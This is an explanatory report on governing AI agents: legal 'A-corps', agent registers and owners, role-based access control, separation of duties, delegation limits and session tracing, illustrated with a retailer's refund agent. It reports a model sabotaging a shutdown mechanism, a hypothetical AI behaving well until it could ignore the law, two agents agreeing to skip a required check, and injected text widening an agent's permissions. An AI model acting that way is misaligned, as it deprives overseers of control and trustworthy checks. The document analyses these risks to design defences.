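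AI systems can copy themselves, change their parts and disappear, which makes it hard to find the right target. Researchers also cannot reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but the models were told both things at once, and either could have caused the change.

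#### A legal entity for agents

Their solution is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would work in four steps:

1. A person forms the A-corp, discloses their ownership to a registry and gives a managing AI the master key.
2. The managing AI issues limited tokens to other AIs. One token might allow purchases of up to $100, while another might only allow an AI to read settings.
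3. A bank or supplier checks the token's signature against the registry and rejects any request outside the token's limits.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator traces the token back to the master key, the A-corp and its human owner.

The law would treat every action taken with a valid token as the A-corp's own. The A-corp therefore could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, and nobody would have to decide whether a group of sub-agents counted as one agent or several.

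Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to provide thick identification as well. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the managing AI could lose both if a sub-agent ran up damages. The managing AI would therefore give broad powers only to AIs that shared its goals, and A-corps that chose badly would go broke. This is a prediction about a market that does not yet exist. Even if it is right, badly run A-corps could do a lot of harm before they failed.

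They doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. Someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and some businesses would rather not know who is behind an agent. They therefore want the law to eventually require A-corps for AIs that act independently in public.

#### Objections to A-corps

Some legal scholars oppose letting algorithms control businesses. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), favours a ban because he expects such businesses to be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that the businesses would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of access to US markets and computing power. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), would keep responsibility with people and the companies that deploy agents. They argue that existing technical and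 commercial controls already constrain agents substantially.

Another objection is that an AI without consciousness should have no legal status. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) replies that corporations, trusts and states have legal status without being conscious. Arbel and colleagues' argument similarly requires only that AIs behave as if they had goals. These replies show that the law could create A-corps, but they don't establish whether it should.

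Giving AIs control of property might help a dangerous AI, which could behave well until it had enough resources to ignore the law. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts could seize an A-corp's assets and that other A-corps would have reasons to help stop it. But the threat of seizure would not deter an AI that expected to escape the courts. If A-corps came to control much of the economy, Arbel and colleagues propose that governments tax and regulate them, which assumes people would still have the political power to do so.

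A-corps would also have limited liability, so their owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If an A-corp with €10,000 caused €60,000 of damage, its victims could be €50,000 short. A court could hold the owner personally liable in some cases, for example if the A-corp had too little capital for its business. Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was needed.

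For a company trying to find out who answers for an agent, the main limitation is that an A-corp's registered owner is its financial owner. If the retailer put its refund agent into an A-corp, the public registry might lead to the retailer's shareholders. Finding Priya would still require the retailer's own register.

### The refund agent's register entry

An agent register can be a database or, for a small company, a spreadsheet. The refund agent's entry might look like this:

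| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AG-0147 | Connects the entry to the agent's account and logs |
| Accountable owner | Priya Nair, head of customer support, since 1 March 2026 | Identifies who answers for the agent and can stop it |
| Technical custodian | Tom Weber, platform engineer | Identifies who can investigate and repair it |
| Purpose | Refund customers for late, damaged or missing orders | Helps a reviewer spot uses that nobody approved |
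| Permitted tools | Read orders; pay refunds, with human approval above €200; start the payments sub-agent | Sets out what the agent can do |
| Data | Customers' names, addresses, orders and complaints | Indicates what a leak could expose |
| Risk level | Medium: pays out money and reads personal data | Determines how closely to check it |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Tells Priya when to reconsider its purpose and access |
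| Expiry | 1 June 2027 | Ends its access unless someone renews it |
| Status | Active | Separates working agents from drafts, suspended agents and retired ones |

Lena is not in the entry because she is one of many possible users, and the session registry records who starts each run.

The identifier has to stay the same when the agent changes. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a persistent identifier that appears in every log entry and is cryptographically linked to the agent's model version and configuration. Keeping the identifier persistent could conflict with linking it to a model version when the supplier replaces the model. The retailer can meet both requirements by keeping the identifier AG-0147 and recording each change as a new version under it.

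The purpose should be narrow enough to exclude some tasks. "Customer support" would cover almost any task the department might give the agent, including offering discounts to customers who threaten to leave. The list of tools should come directly from the access system, because a list that Tom types by hand will probably stop matching the agent's real permissions.

An expiry date takes effect even if Priya does nothing, whereas a review date only works if she acts on it. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an administrator can give an agent a bundle of permissions with an end date, and the agent's sponsor receives a notice as the date approaches. The sponsor can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor ignores the notice, the agent loses the access. Refunds could therefore stop on 1 June because Priya was on holiday, so the notice should also go to her deputy.

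### Recording the owner before issuing a credential

The retailer should fill in the owner field before it gives the refund agent a credential. The agent cannot pay anybody without a credential, but once it has a working payments key, it can do its job without an owner, and the people who benefit from it have little reason to stop it over a blank field. Naming the owner first also lets them ask why the agent needs customers' addresses, rather than take on an agent with whatever access it has already been given.

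Engineers who don't yet know who will own an experimental agent can build it with invented customer records and a test payments system, with the builder as temporary owner. The retailer has to choose a permanent owner only when the agent needs live access.

Kurtz and Krawiecka require each agent to have, before deployment, a written business justification, a designated human owner, a statement of the minimum access it needs, a security review and a registry entry. These requirements could still come too late if developers use live credentials while building the agent.

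Microsoft's sponsor requirement enforces part of the rule, but the software can check only that the sponsor is an eligible person or group, not that they are the right choice. According to the consultancy Simform, Microsoft's agent-building tool Copilot Studio creates an identity for each new agent before anyone has reviewed or published it, so the sponsor recorded at that point is normally the agent's builder.

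### Two registry designs

Kurtz and Krawiecka's registry is part of their Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a proposed framework for managing the accounts and credentials that software uses. The registry would record each identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access, connected systems and next review.

The taxonomy covers service accounts, access tokens and automated workflows as well as agents, so the refund agent could have two entries if it had an account and a separate payments token. Such a registry would help the retailer find forgotten credentials, but Priya could see everything her agent can do only if the retailer linked the entries.

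In the first six months, an organisation would search its systems for existing identities, including those staff set up without approval, and look for an owner for each. Kurtz and Krawiecka set a target of assigning owners to more than 90% of active identities in that time. A company with 5,000 active identities could meet the target with almost 500 still unowned. They acknowledge that the plan also lacks long-term testing.

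In Entra Agent ID, a working product from Microsoft, the unit is the agent identity. Each identity comes from a "blueprint", a parent definition that can produce many identities, and administrators can list all the identities that came from one blueprint. If the wholesale department created its copy from the refund agent's blueprint, Tom could easily find it in that list, but a copy that a colleague made by pasting the prompt into a new blueprint would not appear there.

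Several agents can share one identity. In Microsoft Foundry, another Microsoft tool for building agents, the unpublished agents in a project share an identity, and each agent gets its own when it is published. A log that recorded only the identity could not be used to tell a project's unpublished agents apart.

The taxonomy calls for a designated human owner, but Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent identity, including at most five groups. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in a third-party tracker of Microsoft's documentation, records that Microsoft changed its description of sponsors' powers in September. Sponsors cannot re-enable an agent identity they have disabled or restore one they have provisionally deleted. Priya could therefore stop the refund agent, and Tom, as its technical owner, could restart it. If the retailer had left the optional owner field empty,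 an administrator would have to restart the agent.

#### When a sponsor leaves

If Priya resigned, the taxonomy would have the retailer transfer ownership and update the registry, but the retailer would choose her successor. Microsoft's default successor is the sponsor's manager. Its documentation is less clear about how the transfer happens:

- Microsoft's overview of agent governance states that the transfer is automatic.
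- Microsoft's setup instructions list it as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for staff who move or leave.
- Microsoft's implementation guidance describes an automatic transfer even without a workflow, but warns that nobody receives an alert.

Simform reads the setup instructions strictly and concludes that the transfer requires both the workflow and an entry in the departing employee's "manager" field, and that if either is missing, the agent keeps running under a former employee's name. An organisation should test the process with a trial account before relying on it. Even a successful transfer could make Priya's manager accountable for an agent they had never heard of.

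A second sponsor would reduce the risk. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (2026), a page of the same tracker, lists preview features that let administrators require a minimum number of sponsors and ask for periodic reconfirmation.

### Signed credentials instead of a central register

A central register works best when everyone who needs to identify an agent trusts the organisation that runs the register. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that central registrars are poorly suited to agents that can be copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. In the decentralised alternative, the agent carries a signed credential linking it to its owner.

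Suppose an outside payments company wants to check the refund agent's authority:

1. The agent receives a public key and a private key. Its identifier comes from the public key, and it uses the private key to prove that the identifier belongs to it.
2. The retailer signs a statement that this identifier acts for Priya Nair, may refund up to €200 without further approval and has authority until 1 June 2027.
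3. The agent sends the statement with a refund request, which it signs with its private key.
4. The payments company checks both signatures, the amount and the expiry date, and looks up whether the retailer has revoked the credential.

The payments company can do all this without seeing the retailer's register. A colleague who copies only the agent's prompt does not get its private key, so the copy cannot use the credential. If the colleague copies the key too, the payments company cannot tell from a signature which of the two agents made it.

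A valid key also keeps working if someone secretly replaces the model. Ramil and colleagues therefore add a fingerprint of the model and checks on the agent's behaviour over time. A supplier's legitimate update would presumably also change the fingerprint, so the retailer would need to approve and record a new one.

Ordinary software should carry out these checks, not the agent's AI model. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents used similar credentials to verify each other. In one run, two agents agreed to skip one agent's check of the other, although their stated policy required it.

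Signed credentials are most useful between organisations. Inside the retailer, staff already have a registrar they can trust, and a central register is simpler. The decentralised design also needs some shared infrastructure so that outsiders can check whether an issuer has revoked a credential. Ramil and colleagues note that such systems generally use a blockchain for this.

The signature proves only that the retailer named Priya when it issued the credential. If she resigned in April 2027, the credential would still name her until the retailer revoked it or it expired on 1 June.

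## Role hierarchies for permissions, people and agents

The refund agent's register entry lists its tools and names Priya Nair as its owner. The retailer still has to decide which permissions the agent's account should have, who can overrule Priya, and how much authority the agent may pass to its payments sub-agent. People use the term "role hierarchy" for three different structures, one for each of these decisions.

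In a permission hierarchy, a senior access role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If "refund issuer" sits above "order reader", anyone who can issue refunds can also read orders. An accountability ladder is the chain of people, from operator to executive, to whom staff escalate questions about an agent. Lena Ortiz is near the bottom of the refund agent's ladder, and Priya is higher up. A delegation tree shows which agents start and instruct others. For example, the refund agent sits above its payments sub-agent.

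A senior access role carries more permissions than a junior one, whereas a senior manager makes bigger decisions but may have no reason to access the payments system.

In *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control*, Moffett and Lupu (1999) similarly distinguished hierarchies in human organisations by kind (a physician is a kind of health-care provider), activity (accounts payable is part of financial accounting) and supervision (the organisation chart). They argued that managers should not normally inherit their subordinates' permissions, because managers in large organisations delegate work and then review it. A finance director who inherited every permission in the department could both prepare a payment and approve it.

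The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. Priya is the refund agent's owner and the most senior person in customer support, so an engineer might run the agent with her permissions. If she can approve refunds above €200, the agent could then approve its own requests. The register would still look correct because it would still name the right owner. The reverse mistake is to give Priya all the agent's permissions because she is above it. She needs to be able to stop the agent, but that doesn't require permission to pay refunds herself.

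*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts people and software into one "principal hierarchy" with five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. This hierarchy helps trace a request from Lena down to a payment. It cannot replace the accountability ladder, because Priya, Tom Weber and the retailer's executives all fall into the operator layer.

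### The formal model

In role-based access control, an organisation attaches permissions to roles and then assigns users to the roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave three basic rules:

1. A user can carry out a transaction only while the user has an active role.
2. The user must have authorization for that role.
3. The role must have authorization for that transaction.

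The rules set necessary conditions, so an organisation can add further limits. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, a trainee holds the supervisor role but can use only part of it.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, expressed the approach in sets and relations:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The set of users | Lena, Priya, the refund agent |
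| R | The set of roles | Order reader, refund issuer, refund approver |
| P | The set of permissions | Read an order, pay a refund of up to €200, and others |
| S | The set of sessions | Every run of the agent |
| UA ⊆ U × R | User assignment: which users hold which roles | (refund agent, refund issuer) |
| PA ⊆ P × R | Permission assignment: which permissions belong to which roles | (read an order, order reader) |
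| r₁ ≥ r₂ | Role r₁ is senior to r₂, or the same role, and has all its permissions | Refund issuer ≥ order reader |

U × R is the set of every possible pairing of a user with a role, and ⊆ means "is a subset of", so UA is the set of pairings the organisation has chosen. A user can hold many roles, and a role can have many users. Likewise, a role can have many permissions, and a permission can belong to many roles.

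The relation ≥ is a partial order, which means that every role inherits its own permissions, that r₁ ≥ r₃ whenever r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₂ ≥ r₃, and that two different roles cannot inherit from each other. If they did, they would have identical permissions and one would be redundant. The order is "partial" because some pairs of roles may be unranked.

The full set of permissions for a role r is:

perms(r) = { p ∈ P : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some role r′ with r ≥ r′ }

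In words, collect everything attached to r and to every role below it.

Each session belongs to one user and activates some of that user's roles. The session has the combined permissions of its active roles. A person with a powerful role can leave it inactive until they need it, which supports least privilege. Sandhu and colleagues let the user choose which roles to activate. That works less well if the user is an AI agent, because a misleading message could lead the agent to activate a role it doesn't need. The software that starts the agent should choose the active roles instead.

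Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) mentioned the same extension but left it out for simplicity. Their proposal became the American industry standard INCITS 359 in 2004, according to NIST. The model's inventors therefore foresaw the extension needed to treat the refund agent as a user, but did not work it out.

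### Permissions for the refund agent

The retailer needs three roles and five permissions. It can arrange the roles in a single line by seniority, with the approver above the issuer and the issuer above the reader. It can also arrange them in a fork, with the issuer and the approver both directly above the reader and neither senior to the other.

| Role | Permissions attached directly | Total in a line | Total in a fork |
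|---|---|---|---|
| Order reader | Read an order | 1 | 1 |
| Refund issuer | Pay a refund of up to €200; request a larger refund; start the payments sub-agent | 4 | 4 |
| Refund approver | Approve a larger refund | 5 | 2 |

The refund agent holds the issuer role, so under either arrangement it has that role's own three permissions and inherits a fourth, to read an order. In the line, an approver inherits all four of the issuer's permissions and could request a €500 refund and then approve it. In the fork, an approver can read the order and approve a request, but cannot make one.

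The retailer might also create a "head of customer support" role above both branches, which would inherit all five permissions, and assign Priya to it. If Tom then ran the agent with Priya's role, the agent would gain only one permission, but that one would remove the human check on large refunds. Assigning Priya directly to the approver role is safer.

Sandhu and colleagues offer another solution, the private role. The retailer would move the permissions that managers should not inherit into a separate role beside the main hierarchy, and assign the agent to that role. Moffett and Lupu object that an organisation with many such exceptions ends up with more roles and a more complicated hierarchy, which cancels much of the benefit of inheritance.

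A fixed limit on each agent's permissions gives some protection against mistakes in the hierarchy. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes "permission boundaries", which cap an agent's permissions regardless of what its roles inherit. Its design also lets a role restrict the values an agent may enter, for example to equipment in three named data centres. If the retailer set the refund agent's boundary at its four permissions and €200, mistakenly assigning the agent to the approver role would have no effect.

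### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means no individual can complete every step of a sensitive transaction. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, one person initiates a payment and another authorises it.

Under static separation, the organisation never lets one user hold both roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues write each such rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. No user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. For instance, an organisation could forbid anyone from holding three of its four purchasing roles. The retailer's rule is ({refund issuer, refund approver}, 2).

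Suppose a customer is owed €500. The agent requests the refund, and the payments system holds it as pending. If the agent then tries to approve the request, the system rejects the attempt because the issuer role doesn't include permission to approve. An administrator who tries to add the agent to the approver role gets an error, because the agent would then hold two roles from the set. The refund stays pending until Priya reviews it.

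The rule also affects the shape of the hierarchy. Sandhu and colleagues left open whether a senior role could combine two roles that exclude each other. The 2001 proposal rules this out by counting inherited roles as well as direct ones. If the retailer arranged its roles in a line, every approver would also count as an issuer, so nobody could hold the approver role. Nobody could hold the head of customer support role either, for the same reason.

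Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought static separation might be too rigid for some businesses. Under their dynamic version, a person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment they initiated. To enforce this, the system must check the user's identity as well as the role. The 2001 proposal instead defines dynamic separation as a ban on having both roles active in the same session. An agent could request a refund in one session and approve it in the next without breaking that rule. Static separation is the better choice for the refund agent, which never has a good reason to approve anything.

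People's duties are harder to separate, because an agent can act as a second identity for the person who uses it. Suppose Lena covers for Priya one afternoon and receives the approver role. She asks the agent to request a €500 refund, and then approves it. The access system records two users, each with a permitted role, but one person controlled both steps. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that separation fails when one individual has two user identifiers. The payments system therefore has to compare the approver with the session's initiating user, not just with the agent.

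An approval also has to come directly from the approver. A customer might write in an email that a manager has already agreed to €500, and the agent might believe it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that can influence an agent's decision from information that grants authority. The agent can use the email to learn what the customer wants, but the payments system should accept an approval only from Priya's authenticated session.

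Roles alone do not stop the agent from splitting the €500 refund into payments of €200, €200 and €100, each within the issuer's permissions. Sandhu and colleagues leave control of sequences of operations out of their model, though they expect organisations to build such controls on top of it. In this case, a cap on the total refunded for each order would be enough.

### The accountability ladder

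Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules determine whether an account may make a payment. They don't determine who may change the rules, and governance frameworks are not much help with this either. Shrestha and colleagues found that the frameworks describe what organisations should do, but rarely assign the decisions to accept remaining risk, declare a system ready or suspend it. The retailer has to assign them itself, perhaps as follows:

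| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Stop one session | Lena |
| Suspend the agent | Tom or the on-call engineer, without asking first; Priya at any time |
| Restart it | Priya, once Tom has confirmed the repair |
| Add a new tool | Priya, after Tom has tested it and a security colleague has checked its permissions |
| Accept the remaining risk | Priya up to a limit set by the executives; the chief operating officer above it |
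| Act when Priya is away | Her named deputy; if the deputy is unavailable, Priya's manager, in emergencies only |

More people can suspend the agent than can restart it, because an unnecessary suspension usually does less harm than letting a faulty agent keep making payments. This would be a bad rule for an agent whose sudden absence would be dangerous, such as one that allocates hospital beds.

Suppose Tom wants to give the agent a tool for issuing gift cards. He knows the tool best, but he shouldn't approve it, for the same reason that the agent shouldn't approve its own refunds. Priya needs enough information to make a real decision. Shrestha and colleagues note that leaders can be accountable for a system without seeing the technical evidence about it, and that NIST's framework doesn't specify what evidence they should ask for. The retailer could require Tom to give Priya a list of the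 permissions the tool adds, the results of his tests and the largest loss it could cause.

The last figure also determines who accepts the risk. Suppose the payments system caps the agent's refunds at €60,000 a day, and the executives have set Priya's limit at the same amount. If gift cards could add €20,000, the total of €80,000 exceeds her limit, so the decision goes to the chief operating officer, who can make it without an account in the payments system.

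Moffett and Lupu see a use for upward inheritance in only a few cases, and one is the absence of a key employee. If that employee is suddenly ill, the immediate superior could inherit their permissions for emergency actions, which someone independent would review later. Moffett and Lupu prefer this to the common practice of leaving a password in an envelope, which makes it impossible to tell who did what. A deputy who knows the refund agent is a better choice than Priya's manager, who may know little about it.

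Moffett and Lupu would also bar people from doing a task they have delegated unless they first revoke the delegation. This makes sense for approving tools, since Priya and her deputy could otherwise give Tom conflicting answers. It makes less sense for suspension, where having two people able to act does no harm. In either case, Priya remains accountable for choosing the deputy.

### Delegation and the subset rule

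Delegation gives an agent limited authority to act for a person or for another agent. Attenuation is the rule that this authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. If A(x) is the set of actions that agent x may take in a given run, then whenever x starts y:

A(y) ⊆ A(x)

Each agent can take only the actions available to the agent that started it, so no agent in the tree can do anything that the agent at the top could not.

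Suppose the refund agent may pay up to €200 on any order, and Lena's customer is owed €50 on order 8812. The agent should authorize the payments sub-agent only to pay €50 on that order. This follows the rule because the refund agent is itself allowed to make that payment. The sub-agent cannot pay €51 or pay a different customer.

A permission hierarchy does not enforce attenuation. Suppose the refund agent shares a payments sub-agent with the finance department's agents, which use it to pay suppliers. The sub-agent holds a "payments operator" role with a limit of €10,000, and when the refund agent starts it, it receives all the permissions in that role. This raises the limit for Lena's request from €200 to €10,000, although every role assignment is valid and the partial order is intact. The hierarchy does not prevent this because inheritance applies between roles, while attenuation applies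 between an agent's run and the run that started it.

Surapani and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the original requester may not have. The sub-agent should apply only the limit of the agent that sent the request, which is €200 for the refund agent and €10,000 for the finance agents.

Giving the sub-agent a role junior to the refund agent's would satisfy the subset rule, but the role could still be broader than the task requires. It might allow refunds of up to €100 on any order, when the task calls for one payment on one order. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original role model, users also cannot pass on permissions at their own discretion, so a doctor who may prescribe medicine cannot give that power to a nurse. Delegation between agents therefore needs a separate mechanism, such as a signed token that carries its own limits.

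Zhou and Zhang review several such mechanisms. In some of them, a model selects the permissions that match the task, and cryptography then prevents any later agent from adding to them. The cryptography gives no protection if the model selects more permissions than the task needs.

The subset rule also doesn't limit totals. If the refund agent starts ten sub-agents and lets each pay up to €200, each complies, but together they can pay €2,000. To keep the whole run within €500, the sub-agents' budgets have to total no more than €500, or a central service has to count their spending. Bounded Agents, a system that Zhou and Zhang review, tracks budgets and each session's history, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. If €200 remained and two sub-agents each asked for €200, simultaneous checks could approve both.

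Moffett and Lupu's stricter rule would be useful here. The refund agent would lose the power to pay order 8812 as soon as it delegated that payment, so the agent and its sub-agent could not both pay the customer.

### Fixed roles and changing tasks

A role has to include every permission its holder might need, but an agent uses only some of them in any one task. Zhou and Zhang add that two plans for the same task can require different permissions. For example, an agent writing a report can process the data locally or send it to an outside service, and only the second plan discloses the data to another company.

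People have the same problem to a lesser degree. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies accepted broad roles for employees because nobody could feasibly set permissions for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and set permissions before the work starts.

#### Attribute-based control

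*LLMAC* (2026) notes that roles cannot easily account for circumstances such as the time or the user's location. Attribute-based access control can, because it tests facts about the user, the resource, the action and the surroundings. With it, the retailer could allow a payment only if the agent is active in the register, the amount is at most €200, and the order belongs to the customer in the current session. With roles alone, the last condition would need a separate role for each customer.

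Such a rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. The payments system should take the customer's identity from the session rather than from the agent, which could copy the wrong name from an email. Attribute rules are also harder to review. To find out who can approve a €500 refund, an auditor might have to evaluate the rules for every user, and the answer could change later that day.

#### Next Generation Access Control

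Next Generation Access Control is an attribute-based standard that grew out of research at NIST. It represents users, resources, their attributes and the policies that connect them as one graph. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and policies that change in response to events.

In the retailer's graph, the refund agent could belong to a group called "support agents", order 8812 could belong to "open orders", and a link between the groups would permit refunds. When the agent pays the customer, an event rule would move the order to "settled orders", and support agents could no longer refund it. This would prevent a second payment without changing the agents' roles. Booth and colleagues list the standard as a candidate for their project but do not report testing it with agents, so judgements of its suitability still rest on its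 design.

#### Per-task permissions

Noyan tested permissions set for each task, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Noyan weighted the 15 possible permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, and the weights totaled 31. An agent received a permission only if two controls allowed it. A role ceiling limited each department to its usual permissions, and a small language model read the task and predicted which permissions it needed.

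On 100 tasks held back for testing, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, compared with granting all 15 permissions to every task. The ceiling and the model together removed 84.4%. A company that already has roles is a more useful baseline, and against it the model removed 78.3% of the weighted permissions that the ceiling had left.

These percentages count every permission removed, including ones the agents needed. With both controls in place, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one necessary permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No configuration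 met both conditions.

Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to the permissions themselves, though a better model might help. For example, "Read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, so a model that grants it correctly may still expose too much. Noyan measured permissions on written tasks and did not run live agents or attack them.

Noyan's study includes a modern version of separation of duties, with rules against dangerous pairs of permissions. For example, an agent that can both read a database and send web requests could leak data. When applied after the language model, these rules never had any effect. Without the model, they reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair. Noyan therefore recommends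 enforcing each rule when the agent tries to use the second permission, which is close to Ferraiolo and Kuhn's dynamic separation.

#### What roles still do well

Per-task permissions would add little benefit for the refund agent, which has four permissions and uses two or three of them for an ordinary €50 refund. The benefit would be much greater for a general-purpose assistant that hundreds of employees use for different kinds of work. A retailer that gives each agent a narrow purpose has already solved much of the problem that per-task permissions address.

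Roles are also easier to review than the alternatives. Sandhu and colleagues expect looking up a role's permissions to be about as easy as looking up its members, so Priya can check both without reading any policy code. But Ferraiolo and colleagues made permission lookup optional in the basic version of their standard because many established systems lacked it.

A role also doesn't depend on the wording of a task. When Noyan's language model worked normally, adding the role ceiling raised the reduction only from 84.2% to 84.4%, and the difference came from two tasks that needed the permissions the ceiling removed. The ceiling becomes useful when someone manipulates the model. If a customer's complaint got into the task description and caused the model to grant every permission, the refund agent would still have only the four permissions of a refund issuer.

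The retailer can therefore keep the issuer role as the upper limit on the agent's permissions and use attribute rules for the amount, the customer and the state of the order. Software outside the agent's AI model should apply both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies enforcing limits outside the model as a particular challenge for providers that must meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements apply to high-risk systems, which could include a customer-service agent if the company also used it in decisions about credit or insurance.

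## Session registries and tracing an action to a person

On 9 September 2026, the payments sub-agent refunds a customer €180 for a lampshade that cost €18. The amount is below the €200 threshold, so no system blocks it. The agent register lists Priya Nair as the owner of the refund agent, which started the sub-agent. But many clerks use the refund agent, and the register has one entry for all their runs. An investigator needs a record of the run that led to this refund to find out who started it and what they asked for.

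### What a session record contains

A session is one bounded run of an agent, with a start, an end and a set of active permissions. The session registry holds a record of every current and past session. At 10:10, just after the wrong refund, it contains these two:

| Field | Refund agent's run | Payments sub-agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Session | S-301 | S-302 |
| Agent and version | AG-0147, version 14 | Payments sub-agent under AG-0147, version 6 |
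| Initiating user | Lena Ortiz | Lena Ortiz |
| Active roles | Refund issuer | Refund issuer, limited to one payment of €180 on order 9043 |
| Parent session | None | S-301 |
| Start | 10:00 | 10:09 |
| Expiry | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Status | Active | Active |

The parent session connects the two records, so an investigator can trace the sub-agent's payment to Lena's request. Tom Weber can use the version to work out which prompt and model were running, even if he has since replaced them. The registry should copy Lena's name from the parent session, not take it from the sub-agent.

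Each run needs its own identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish instances of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical sub-agents apart. The payments sub-agents share a register entry, so that entry would not show which of them had paid the €180.

Some sessions have no obvious initiating user, such as a nightly run that a timer starts to clear old complaints. For these, the retailer should record the schedule and the person who approved it, not the name of a clerk who once handled the complaints. In a group chat, several people with different permissions may instruct the same agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way. The retailer could start a new session for each person's request, but the agent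 might still mix up their instructions if it kept one memory for the whole chat.

A session can also continue after the user who started it has left. Lena might go home at 10:30 while the agent waits for the warehouse to confirm a delivery. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to decide in advance whether credentials should then expire, transfer to somebody else or need new authorisation. For refunds, letting them expire is simplest, since a colleague can start a new session under their own name.

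### The same function under other names

"Session registry" describes a function, and products and standards provide it under several names. An engineer may find the same information in an audit trail, a distributed trace, a table of session keys or the log of a token service. These records often lack a field that the retailer would need:

- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an audit record with identifiers for the workflow, the task and its parent task, along with the calling agent, its permissions and the outcome. It has no field for the person who started the workflow.
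- *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a table that stores each session key's identifier, purpose, expiry time and "owners". These owners are the parties that hold the key, so the field could contain the refund agent but would not lead to Priya.
- *SARC* (2026) proposes a record of the whole chain from the original requester. It separates the agent that chose an action (here the refund agent) from the one that carried it out (the sub-agent), and lists the limits that the system checked. The retailer would still have to look up the owner in its register.

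A distributed trace follows requests from one program to the next, but authority may have passed along a different path. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that one delegation can produce several traces and one trace can include work under several delegations. If the sub-agent sent Lena's refund and another clerk's refund to the payments system in one batch, the trace would show a single call. Each payment therefore needs a session or delegation identifier as well as a trace identifier.

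### Identifying the running software

A session record is useful only if the payments system can identify which program sent a request, which workload identity makes possible. A workload is a running piece of software, such as one copy of the payments sub-agent. Under SPIFFE, an identity service checks the process requesting a credential, for example which machine it runs on and which system account it uses. The service then issues a short-lived certificate or signed token, which the sub-agent presents to the payments system.

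In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that thousands of copies of one agent configuration may run at once, and that workload identity can distinguish them without anyone enrolling each copy by hand. They assessed ten standards and guidelines for agent identity and rated only SPIFFE, together with related work by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, as ready for production use.

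Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE confirms which machine or container is running, but not which AI model is inside it or whether the model behaves as expected. A SPIFFE credential also doesn't identify Lena. The payments system could use one to establish that the genuine sub-agent sent the €180 request, but not on whose behalf.

### Adding the person with token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another. Engineers usually call this standard RFC 8693. The program sends its request to an authorization server, the service that issues an organisation's tokens.

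The request can include two tokens. The subject token represents Lena, the party on whose behalf the program is asking, and the actor token represents the refund agent, the party that will do the work. If the server accepts both, it can issue a combined token with a "subject" claim for Lena and an "actor" claim for the agent. A claim is a statement inside a token, and the server's signature protects it from alteration.

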